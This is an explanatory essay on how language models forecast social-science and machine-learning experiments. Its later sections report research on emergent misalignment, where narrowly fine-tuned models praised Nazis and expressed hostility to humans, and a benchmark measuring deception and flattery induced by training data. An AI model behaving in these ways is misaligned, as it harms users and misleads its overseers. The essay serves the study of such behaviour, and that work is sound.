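The statistical models that outperformed experts at predicting the effects of punishment were trained on hundreds of closely related experiments. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is trained on an enormous amount of text, and it can forecast the result of any experiment that a researcher can describe in words. Several teams have scored such forecasts against real results. The models did well, but their training text includes much of the published social science and could include the results they were asked to predict.

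### Predicting an effect by simulating respondents

For *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues assembled 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. In a typical survey experiment, some respondents might read a message about climate change before saying how much they support a carbon tax, while others answer without reading it.

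GPT-4 did not forecast these effects directly. As taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* (2026) describes, the team gave it profiles of invented people, with their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. GPT-4 also received the experimental material and the answer scale, and estimated how each person would respond. The team then compared the simulated answers across conditions:

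predicted effect = average simulated answer with the message − average simulated answer without it

Suppose the simulated respondents' support for the tax averages 62 out of 100 with the message and 54 without it, while real Americans average 50 and 45. GPT-4 overestimates support by 12 points with the message and by 9 without it. Most of that error cancels when we subtract one average from the other, so the predicted effect of 8 points is only 3 points above the actual effect of 5.

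The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects, at roughly 0.85 for the 2024 version of the study, according to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The average of many people's forecasts was about as accurate. Combining GPT-4's predictions with the human ones gave better forecasts than either alone, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology, so their errors must have partly differed.

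An earlier comparison had a similar result. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked models to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 experts, and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous model.

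Like human forecasters, GPT-4 overestimated effects, predicting them to be about twice their real size. A forecast of double the true effect is as far off as a forecast of zero, so GPT-4's raw predictions may have estimated effect sizes little or no better than predicting zero every time. Halving the predictions would have corrected most of the problem.

GPT-4's predictions had lower correlations with the results of 15 megastudies, which covered 606 effects, but these were still comparable to the correlations for pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason for the drop is that these were field experiments, according to taz. A survey respondent answers moments after reading a message, whereas someone who receives a text about vaccination may forget it over the following days. Treatments in a megastudy also tend to resemble each other, which leaves less variation for any forecaster to predict.

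Simulations also often produce significant effects where human studies did not. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui and colleagues simulated 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that predicts an effect for nearly every treatment will score well if it is tested only on treatments that worked.

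### Forecasting economic trials from their pre-registrations

Vivalt asked models to predict effects directly, without simulating respondents. She collected preregistered studies whose results first appeared in 2026, on subjects such as job search, school phone bans and AI tutoring. All but two were randomised trials. Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from the registration documents without access to the results, and GPT-6 Astra checked them. Most of the 14,103 questions had no clear counterpart among the reported results. After further screening, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

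For each question, a model without internet access received the study's protocol and gave an average forecast and a range. Vivalt converted the forecasts to standard-deviation units. She averaged the squared errors within each paper and then across papers, so that a paper with 200 questions counted no more than a paper with five.

A model's training text should contain nothing from after its training cutoff. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, this left 21 papers from May 2026 onwards. The table compares forecasts for those papers. The last column covers only the 19 for which she could subtract the error from the trials themselves.

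| Forecast | Training cutoff | Mean squared error | Adjusted for sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | – | 0.040 | 0.0383 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | – | 0.035 | 0.0323 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 | 0.0145 |

Three other models had errors of about 0.023 before adjustment. Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for the mean of the other papers. Its forecasts were also close to the right size, since a forecast 0.10 SD higher went with a reported effect about 0.086 SD higher on average. GPT-4's simulations would have needed far more shrinkage, but the two studies used different models, methods and kinds of experiment, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

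### How much of the achievable improvement the models deliver

Even a perfect forecast of a programme's true effect will differ from the reported result, because a trial measures the effect with some error. If the standard error is 0.08 SD, the expected squared error of a perfect forecast is 0.08², or 0.0064. Vivalt therefore subtracted the squared standard error of each result from the squared error of its forecast.

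The adjusted figures make it possible to estimate completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a baseline that a forecast delivers. If the best possible forecast would have no error left after the adjustment, Astra's completeness is:

(0.0383 − 0.0145) ÷ (0.0383 − 0) = 62%

Without the adjustment, the errors for the same 19 papers are 0.0474 for a forecast of zero and 0.0236 for Astra, so Astra would appear to remove only about half of the error.

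The 62% is probably an underestimate, because no forecaster could eliminate all the remaining error. Forecasters can't tell from a protocol whether the teachers will follow their training or whether a rival programme will open in the same town. If such unknowns account for 0.005 of the error, Astra's completeness rises to 71%. If we instead assume no irreducible error, as the 62% does, and use the mean effect in the other papers as the baseline, completeness falls to 55%.

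These percentages depend heavily on a few papers. Across the papers released from February 2026 onwards that allow the adjustment, GPT-5.5's error was 57% lower than that of a forecast of zero effect. Adding the four papers from January raises this to 77%, although GPT-5.5's error hardly changes. Those four papers had unusually large effects, typically around 0.6 SD, which greatly increased the error of the zero forecast but which GPT-5.5 largely predicted.

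Outlying papers also account for much of the models' error. Astra's error ranges from 0.018 to 0.022 depending on which paper is left out, so a single paper contributes about a fifth of the total. Small differences in error between the newest models are therefore weak evidence that one forecasts better than another.

Vivalt also asked the models for the 10th and 90th percentiles of each forecast. If a model is well calibrated, the actual result should fall between them 80% of the time. For five of the six models, it did so between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, which is statistically compatible with 80%. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, at 65.3%. The models also gave wider ranges for questions on which their errors turned out larger, which good coverage alone doesn't guarantee. A team could use the width of the ranges to decide which trials are most worth running.

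No human forecast these trials, so the study doesn't show that the models are better than experts. Vivalt also compares the models with meta-analysis, which predicts a new study's result from past studies of the same kind of programme. Meta-analysis had a mean squared error of 0.095 on her older data, where effects were larger. When she rescaled those effects to match the papers from May onwards, the error fell to 0.035, which was not statistically significantly different from Astra's 0.021 (p = 0.12).

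The trials may also have been easier to forecast than most. Vivalt chose studies with detailed registrations, and models tended to do better on studies with longer descriptions. She could score only outcomes that the researchers had planned and reported in a form she could match.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a forecaster has already seen the result. A person who has heard a result at a seminar can leave the question blank, but a language model may reproduce a result from its training text without any sign that it has done so. If it does, its accuracy on old studies is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones. Few studies check for this. Of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants, in a review cited by Hullman and colleagues, only the early version of the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues tested the models on new material and compared their predictions with human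 ones.

Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of experiments that nobody had published or posted online by its training cutoff, so memory of published results can't explain most of its success. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also gave predictions that correlated well with the results.

A cutoff date is still an imperfect safeguard, because findings often circulate before the paper does. Vivalt found results in seminar abstracts, a conference abstract, presentation slides and an earlier programme report. One seminar abstract was titled "Fun and Change: Video Game Edutainment Promotes Pro-Environmental Behaviour", which reveals the direction of the effect. She excluded every paper with a possible earlier disclosure, even if it concerned only one outcome. She also asked the models to report any results they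 recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept but some for papers she had excluded, so the question could detect at least some recall.

Claude Opus 4.6's error was almost as low as Astra's, although its training data ended in August 2025, at least eight months before the papers in the table came out. If Astra owed its accuracy to leaked results, its lead should have been much larger. GPT-5.1 had an even earlier cutoff and still did better than both simple baselines.

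Vivalt also removed the papers that each model forecast most accurately, as if all of them had leaked. The models still beat the mean of the other papers after she removed up to half of the sample. This check works well for leaks of exact results. It would be less effective if only the fact that a programme "worked" had leaked, since that would improve a forecast without making it one of the most accurate.

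Some protocols described pilot findings, which can hint at the results. In the sample from May onwards, the three papers with such protocols supplied 611 of the 862 questions. Without those papers, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.044 for predicting zero, so its relative advantage was the same. Vivalt can't rule out that some researchers revised their protocols after seeing results, or that the companies' stated training cutoffs are wrong.

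Researchers can avoid relying on cutoffs if they define a complete set of possible experiments, such as every combination of a game's settings, and test the model on a random sample of them. Hullman and colleagues explain that the model's accuracy on these held-out cases is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole set, even if it has memorised some of the set. But the estimate does not apply to experiments outside the set.

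### Language models as stand-ins for people

Some researchers want to go further and replace human participants with simulated ones. Pew Research Center tested this idea (*Appendix B*, 2026) by giving GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 profiles of real respondents to a January 2026 survey and having these "digital twins" answer the same questions. The two models came within 5 percentage points of the real answers on partly different sets of questions, so it would be hard to predict which simulated answers to trust. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports another study in which digital twins didn't yet replicate the views of the people they modelled.

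Simple baselines also do well at predicting individuals. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study of 27 models that predicted how 1,511 Serbian adults would react to social-media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time on average, but always guessing the most common reactions would have been right about 79.3% of the time. In a second test, with only "like" and "dislike" as answers, the best models were right about 67% of the time, while always answering "like" would have been right almost 70% of the time. These models still distinguished likes from dislikes better than chance. Their success rates on the two averaged about 65.5%, compared with 50% for always answering "like".

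A model can fail in these ways and still forecast experiments well, because its errors about individuals cancel if they are unrelated to the treatment. But even small errors bias the result if they are related to whatever the researcher is comparing. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model classified 90% of cases correctly, but a regression on its answers was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

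Their reply to this problem is to use some human data to correct the model. In the simplest version:

corrected average = model's average for everyone + (human average − model's average for the people surveyed)

Suppose a model's answers for the profiles of 10,000 people average 60. Researchers survey a random 200 of those people, whose answers average 52, while the model's answers for the same 200 average 58. The corrected estimate is 60 + (52 − 58) = 54. The method doesn't require an accurate model, but an inaccurate one adds little precision. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the result was at most as precise as an estimate from 11,275 human decisions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* (2026) calls replacing people with models unreliable and examines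 ways to use predictions alongside human data.

Simulated answers also vary less than real ones, which makes effects look larger in standard-deviation units. Researchers can avoid this by dividing effects by the standard deviation of real people's answers, as Vivalt did. Accuracy may also differ between groups. Bickley notes that GPT-4 predicted the 70 experiments somewhat better for white and Republican Americans than for others.

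Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, objects that language models match patterns in text and do not hold beliefs that they update consistently. If a model generates respondents one after another while its earlier answers stay in the prompt, its predictions can drift or depend on the order of the respondents. Madden recommends generating each respondent independently and checking the results against human data, and warns against treating a model's outputs as calibrated probabilities. Vivalt's later results weaken that warning for direct forecasts, since the ranges were about right. A model can be calibrated over many questions even if it does not update beliefs consistently.

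The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which each new generation of models learns from simulated results and then produces more of them. This risk is serious if journals publish simulations as findings, but much smaller if researchers use a model to make a forecast and then run the experiment with people.

Supporters of simulation acknowledge many of these faults. The researcher Jacy Anthis, for example, says that models give biased, flattering and insufficiently varied answers and generalise poorly to new settings (Stanford University, 2025). He expected that another year of work could lead to substantial improvements. Forecasts of effects have improved since then, but the tests of digital twins suggest that simulating particular people is still difficult.

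### A baseline that has absorbed the theories

A language model can forecast a result without anyone stating a theory, so its forecasts can serve as a baseline for people who have a theory. This baseline is much harder to beat than a forecast of zero. If a theory's supporters had forecast the trials in the 19 papers with an adjusted error of 0.026, they would have improved on zero by 0.0123, about half of Astra's improvement of 0.0238.

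The comparison does not show that the theory is only half right, because Astra had more information to draw on. It could use everything in the protocols and past trials of similar programmes, which show how large such effects usually are, while a theory may cover only one of the mechanisms involved. Astra's training text probably also includes publications on the theory, the experiments that support it and the criticisms of it, so Astra may have relied on the theory for some of its forecasts. If so, those forecasts were accurate partly because the theory is true.

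A theory's supporters may beat the model for reasons unrelated to the theory. They may know the town where a trial took place, or they may have been lucky on the few papers with large effects. The published literature also tends to exaggerate effects, so someone who expects smaller ones could beat a model that hasn't corrected for this. But if supporters keep beating the model after researchers have allowed for these explanations, the theory contains information that the model failed to get from the literature. Beating a forecast of zero effect would be much weaker evidence, because common sense is often enough to do that.

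Theorists can learn more by combining the two forecasts:

result = a + b × model's forecast + c × theory's forecast

Researchers would estimate a, b and c from some trials and test the formula on others. If including the theory's forecast reduces error on the new trials, the theory adds predictive information, even if the theory alone is less accurate than the model. The human forecasts of the 70 survey experiments passed a test of this kind, since combining them with GPT-4's predictions improved accuracy.

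Another approach is to give the theory to the model and see whether its forecasts improve. Manning, Zhu and Horton did something similar in *Automated Social Science: Language Models as Scientist and Subjects*, using simulated negotiations, bail hearings, job interviews and auctions. The language model could predict the direction of effects but not their size, and its predictions improved when the team gave it an explicit causal model. However, that causal model came from data on the same simulated scenarios, and the participants were also language models, so this doesn't show that a theory of human behaviour would help as much.

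Such a test would need many trials. When Vivalt repeated identical requests, the error of one model, Claude Fable 5, fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296 by chance. An 8% improvement after adding a theory to the prompt could therefore also be chance. If adding a well-known theory brought no improvement, that would be ambiguous too, because the model may already be using the theory. New theories are easier to test this way, since testing an old one would require a model trained only on text from before the theory existed.

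The baseline also changes over time. New models are trained on data that includes the results of past contests, and Bickley points out that companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, so researchers need to save its forecasts when they make the comparison.

Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies whose results a model can already predict closely. The useful studies for testing a theory are those where its predictions differ from the model's, just as researchers comparing two rival theories need studies where the theories' predictions differ.

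## Recorded predictions of experiments on AI systems

Researchers have occasionally recorded what they expected experiments on AI systems to show. Some of these experiments are about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Forecasts of their results could bear on alignment frameworks, which are general accounts of how AI systems acquire goals and dispositions. The Social Science Prediction Platform has forecasts for more than 100 projects, but the public record for alignment experiments seems to consist of one small survey, one exercise on a web forum, one benchmark on which language models do the forecasting, and some scattered remarks. Forecasts of other experiments with AI give some idea of how hard such results are to predict.

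### An accidental discovery

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Owain Evans, who directs the non-profit TruthfulAI and is not the Evans who reviewed forecast surveys, described the discovery on the podcast AXRP (2025). His team wanted to know whether models can describe their own habits. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, each pairing a request for simple code with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it.

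The fine-tuned model gave itself a low score for alignment, which made a member of the team curious, so he asked it open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. When he asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes chose leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King.

The team then changed the training data to see what caused this. When the answers contained secure code, the misalignment almost disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users asked for insecure code, for example because they were taking a class on computer security. The effect therefore seemed to depend on the model giving bad code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

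### What researchers expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. Respondents judged how surprising each finding would be on a long list that mixed the team's actual findings with other plausible ones. According to Owain Evans's announcement of the paper, respondents found the actual results highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans.

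The mixed list was a good idea, because a questionnaire about a single strange result would have given the answer away. But the survey is hard to use as a forecast. Evans called it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, and gave neither the number of respondents nor their ratings. A rating of surprise is also not a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier or log score from it.

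The ratings of the invented findings matter as much as those of the real ones. Suppose respondents gave the real findings an average surprise rating of 8 out of 10. If they gave the invented findings an average of 3, they expected the wrong results. If they gave the invented findings an average of 8 too, they may have found every item unlikely, which would be reasonable if each describes one specific outcome among many.

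In the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the *Nature* version of the paper, the team made the broader claim that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behaviour. Owain Evans added in the 80,000 Hours interview that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that implied it. One dated prediction from before 2025 would refute the claim, but finding none would be weaker evidence than a survey, because most researchers never write down what they expect.

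The referees in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* disagreed about how surprising the result was. One called the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought it unsurprising, because earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so a narrow dataset could remove refusal everywhere.

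The second referee wrote this after reading the result, so it can't count as a prediction, but researchers can still test it. If the training had removed the model's tendency to refuse, the model should have helped with harmful requests. It mostly refused them, as Owain Evans (2025) reported in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, and it behaved quite differently from a model that the team had deliberately trained to comply. The authors replied to the referee that refusal concerns misuse by people with bad intentions, whereas their model gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

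Even a larger, better documented survey would be weak evidence of how well alignment researchers usually predict experiments. The team had no theory that led them to look for the effect. They came across something strange and wrote a paper about it, which became well known partly because the effect was strange. The same problem arises with the lost wallets. A fair measure of accuracy would need forecasts for a set of experiments chosen before anyone knew which results would be surprising.

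### How much misalignment there was to predict

A forecaster would also have needed to know which questions the team would ask. The most prominent figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions the team selected because they brought out the behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A prediction of 5% would have been off by about 1 percentage point on the 48 questions and by 15 on the eight.

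The rate also varies with the model and the training data. The table combines figures from the AXRP interview, the replies to the referees, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
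|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, eight selected questions | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4o, questions fixed in advance | Insecure code | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | 48% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | Insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | Bad advice | 18–39% |

One referee pointed out that for every model except GPT-4o, the rate on the questions fixed in advance was about 3% or less. The authors replied with higher figures for GPT-4.1 and argued that the exact size of the effect matters little, since it depends on the model and the prompt. Their defence of the discovery is reasonable, because they had set out to show that the effect exists, and a model that tells even a few users in a hundred to harm themselves is a serious problem. But it leaves a forecaster without a definite quantity to predict.

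Some critics doubt that the low rates show anything unusual. A commenter on the post by Turner and colleagues noted that GPT-4o's 5.7% on the questions fixed in advance was almost the same as the 5.2% for the model trained to comply with harmful requests. The position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports similar rates after training on data with no malicious content. Models trained on unusual aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and those trained on scatological preferences did so 4.5% of the time. A forecast about insecure code is therefore informative only if it specifies how the rate will compare with that of a suitable control.

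*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment in models through narrow training, then seemed to remove it with only a few good examples. But the good and bad examples differed in length, which largely explained the quick recovery. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours change, so two forecasters could agree on the overall rate and still expect very different behaviour.

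### Forecasts of how AI affects programmers

The forecasts with the clearest numbers come from an experiment on people who use AI, and do not bear directly on alignment. In July 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 real tasks from these projects, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools.

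METR asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict how AI tools would change the time programmers took to complete a task. The programmers made their own forecasts before the trial and estimated the effect again afterwards.

| Source | Change in time per task | Distance from the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 58 points |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 points |
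| Programmers, before | −24% | 43 points |
| Programmers, afterwards | −20% | 39 points |
| "No effect" | 0% | 19 points |
| Measured effect | +19% | – |

All the groups expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2% to 39% longer, but even its lower end is far from the forecasts. A forecast of no effect would have been much more accurate than any group's forecast, as it was in the nudge studies. The programmers came closest, perhaps because they knew the projects, but doing the tasks hardly changed their minds. Without random assignment, their reports afterwards would have seemed to confirm the forecasts.

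The result applies to a particular kind of programmer and to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial later that year. In February 2026, it reported that AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for programmers from the first trial (95% confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

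The programmers' original forecast of 24% would fit the later estimate for returning participants, but that doesn't make the forecast right, since it was about the first trial. It does show that the treatment can change considerably within a year, a difficulty that forecasters of nudges and cash transfers hardly face.

### Predicting machine-learning results

AI researchers constantly have to guess which changes will improve their systems. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested how well people and language models do this. They took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model the team fine-tuned on past results was right 64.4% of the time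 on the same ideas and 77% of the time on the full test set. Models without this fine-tuning did no better than chance.

These pairs are a hard test because researchers seldom publish an idea that obviously fails. Even so, the result gives little reason to expect AI experts to predict AI experiments better than economists predict economics experiments.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five language models to predict scores, because choosing between two ideas doesn't require estimating how much better one is. They started with working solutions to eight small machine-learning competitions, on tasks such as identifying dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. Three of the models proposed and implemented 288 changes to these solutions. For half of the changes, the team had asked for something that would make the score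 worse but that a competent researcher might still suggest. They analysed 269 changes after excluding failed runs and unusable predictions.

The forecasting model received the task, the existing code and its score, the proposed idea and the exact changes to the code. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. Their R² is the squared correlation between predicted and actual changes. Unlike the R² in the Fragile Families Challenge, it does not measure whether the predicted changes are the right size. The last column of the table is R² divided by the slope.

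| Model | R² | Slope: rise in prediction per 1 SD of actual change | Correct direction | Rise in actual change per 1 SD of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

About 43% of the proposed changes improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would have been right at most 57% of the time, well below the 82% for Opus 5.5. Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would deliver about 70% of the gain over a random pick that the best idea would.

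They also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. For an improvement of 2 SD, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 SD. But even an ideal forecaster would show this pattern, because the largest improvements are usually partly luck, which nobody can predict. If half of the variation in outcomes were unpredictable, the slope of an ideal forecaster's predictions against outcomes would be 0.5.

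The last column makes it easier to judge whether the predictions are too small. When Opus 5.5 predicted that one idea would do 1 SD better than another, the actual difference averaged 0.80 SD. The figure is below 1 for all five models, so they exaggerated the differences between ideas, and shrinking their predictions somewhat would probably have made them more accurate.

Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for a task on toxic comments and 0.39 for one on dog breeds. On the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large model weights as a way to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a fall of 1.29 SD, but the score rose by 1 SD.

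Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they can't estimate the irreducible error or say how close an R² of 0.49 is to the best possible. They also limited the runs to 15 minutes. The forecasts were of scores, which are much better defined than misalignment, and nothing in the study shows that a model that can predict scores can also predict misalignment.

### Predicting misalignment from training data

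Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, wrote more than 5,000 questions to test predictions of misalignment. Each question combines one of 17 models, one of 32 sets of training data and one of 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or flattery. The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the data will make the behaviour significantly more common, and that the increase will be larger than the changes that harmless training data cause in the same model. Many discussions of emergent misalignment lack this control.

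To find the answers, the team trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each behaviour, with one bad option per question. They scored forecasters on the five most capable models and on held-back datasets, much like the situation of a company about to train a new system. The behaviour became more common in about 22% of these test cases.

Leading language models did poorly when the team simply described a case and asked for a probability. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Models that predicted their own behaviour did worse than chance.

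The team's own method worked better. A language model reads the training data and scores how strongly the examples encourage the behaviour in question. A second score measures how strongly they push towards the bad behaviour they encourage most. A simple statistical formula then combines these scores with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model shows it before training. This method had an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134. Always predicting the overall frequency of 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17, so the method reduced that error by roughly a fifth.

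The formula relied almost entirely on the second, broader score. This favours the account of emergent misalignment in which models take on a generally bad character, or persona. Owain Evans also finds that account plausible. If models instead learned specific bad habits, the score for the behaviour in question should predict the results better. But this is weak evidence, because both scores came from the same reader and probably rise and fall together. Many of the datasets were also either deliberately harmful or entirely harmless, and a forecaster could do fairly well just by telling these apart.

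The 426 test questions are not fully independent. A single dataset can supply up to 80 questions, one for each combination of five models and 16 behaviours, so all 426 could come from as few as six datasets. Multiple-choice answers are also only a proxy for what a model does in conversation. When the team used its scores to remove suspicious examples from real training data, models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad options but did little better on a test of open-ended behaviour.

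### Forecasts connected to a framework

The economists, programmers and language models in these studies gave their own opinions and were not asked to apply an alignment framework. An exercise in March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, came closer to that. Alex Turner and his collaborators were studying a small neural network that moved a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Before publishing their analysis, the team invited readers to predict the findings.

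Turner advocates shard theory, the view that training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations, instead of one overall goal. Readers predicted which features of a maze would affect whether the mouse reached the cheese. They also estimated the probability that the team could edit the network's internal activity to make the mouse ignore the cheese without much affecting its visits to the corner. Readers also predicted whether the network would turn out to have a single objective, several that depended on context, or something stranger.

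The team later showed that such edits worked. Subtracting one pattern of activity made the mouse largely ignore the cheese, and changing activity elsewhere in the network could draw it towards a chosen part of the maze. There appears to be no published comparison of how supporters and critics of shard theory had answered, so the exercise doesn't show whether the theory helped anyone predict the results. The question about objectives bears most directly on the theory, but unlike the questions about editing, which had definite answers, it depends on how someone interprets the network, and supporters of the theory did the interpreting.

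The second case is a comment on the post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues about emergent misalignment. The commenter argued that the effect is nothing special, because a model that learns any concept from a few examples will apply it to similar cases. The commenter then listed some predictions explicitly to test this view, including that base models, which have not yet been trained to be helpful assistants, would need far fewer training steps before they gave misaligned answers.

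This is a dated forecast from a stated theory, which is rare, but it has no probabilities and no definition of "far fewer". The result may also have been known already. In an April 2025 talk, at least several weeks before the comment, Owain Evans said that the effect seemed to appear earlier in base models, though he did not know how robust that finding was.

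## Using forecasts to compare alignment frameworks

Supporters of different alignment frameworks often disagree about whether experiments on current AI systems can test their views. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise arguments that AI will destroy humanity, mainly for being unfalsifiable. They add that the AI safety community has no standard argument or central text to respond to. Safety researchers also want better predictions. The *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, calls for a science of alignment that can predict when and why an intervention will make a model misbehave.

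Alex Turner, who advocates shard theory, complained on LessWrong that people rarely bet or give numbers when they discuss existential risk from AI. He argued that a theory that concentrates its probability on what actually happens should gain credibility over one that spreads its probability over many outcomes. The log score rewards forecasts in the same way.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

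In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spent many hours looking for predictions on which they disagreed. They disagreed more about the pace of AI progress than about how AI systems acquire goals, but their search shows how hard it is to turn a general outlook into a forecast. Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually, so that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone.

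Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, because Yudkowsky kept saying that reality surprised people who thought like Christiano. Yudkowsky doubted that they would find a suitable question. Both men believed that their views fitted the present world, so both would forecast a benchmark by extending its trend and arrive at similar numbers. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about how to define a break in a trend. He also expected developers to keep benchmark scores on trend by optimising for the benchmarks.

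They came closer with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Christiano gave a one-third chance that a machine would prove it before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky's probability was higher, mainly because he doubted that growth would reach 7% before the world ended, which would have made a bet difficult to collect on. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the dialogues, reports that the participants tended to talk past each other and struggled to find predictions that would test their worldviews.

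Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. By the log score, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit on Christiano if it happened, because he had given it twice the probability. If it didn't happen, Christiano would gain only log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) = 0.13 bits on Yudkowsky.

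On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that the model was tested in two exam sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. A prediction market on the question later resolved to yes. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

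Yudkowsky therefore won his bit, but Christiano had explained in advance why the result would be weak evidence about their larger dispute. Neither man had studied the question carefully, Christiano had never worked in the field, and both were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. There was almost no trend to extend, and investment had been low, so the bet hardly tested Christiano's belief that progress is smooth in crowded fields. When a reader objected that a whole bit was too much credit, Christiano agreed that observers need not change their views that much. He noted that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, when the real question was whose model was right.

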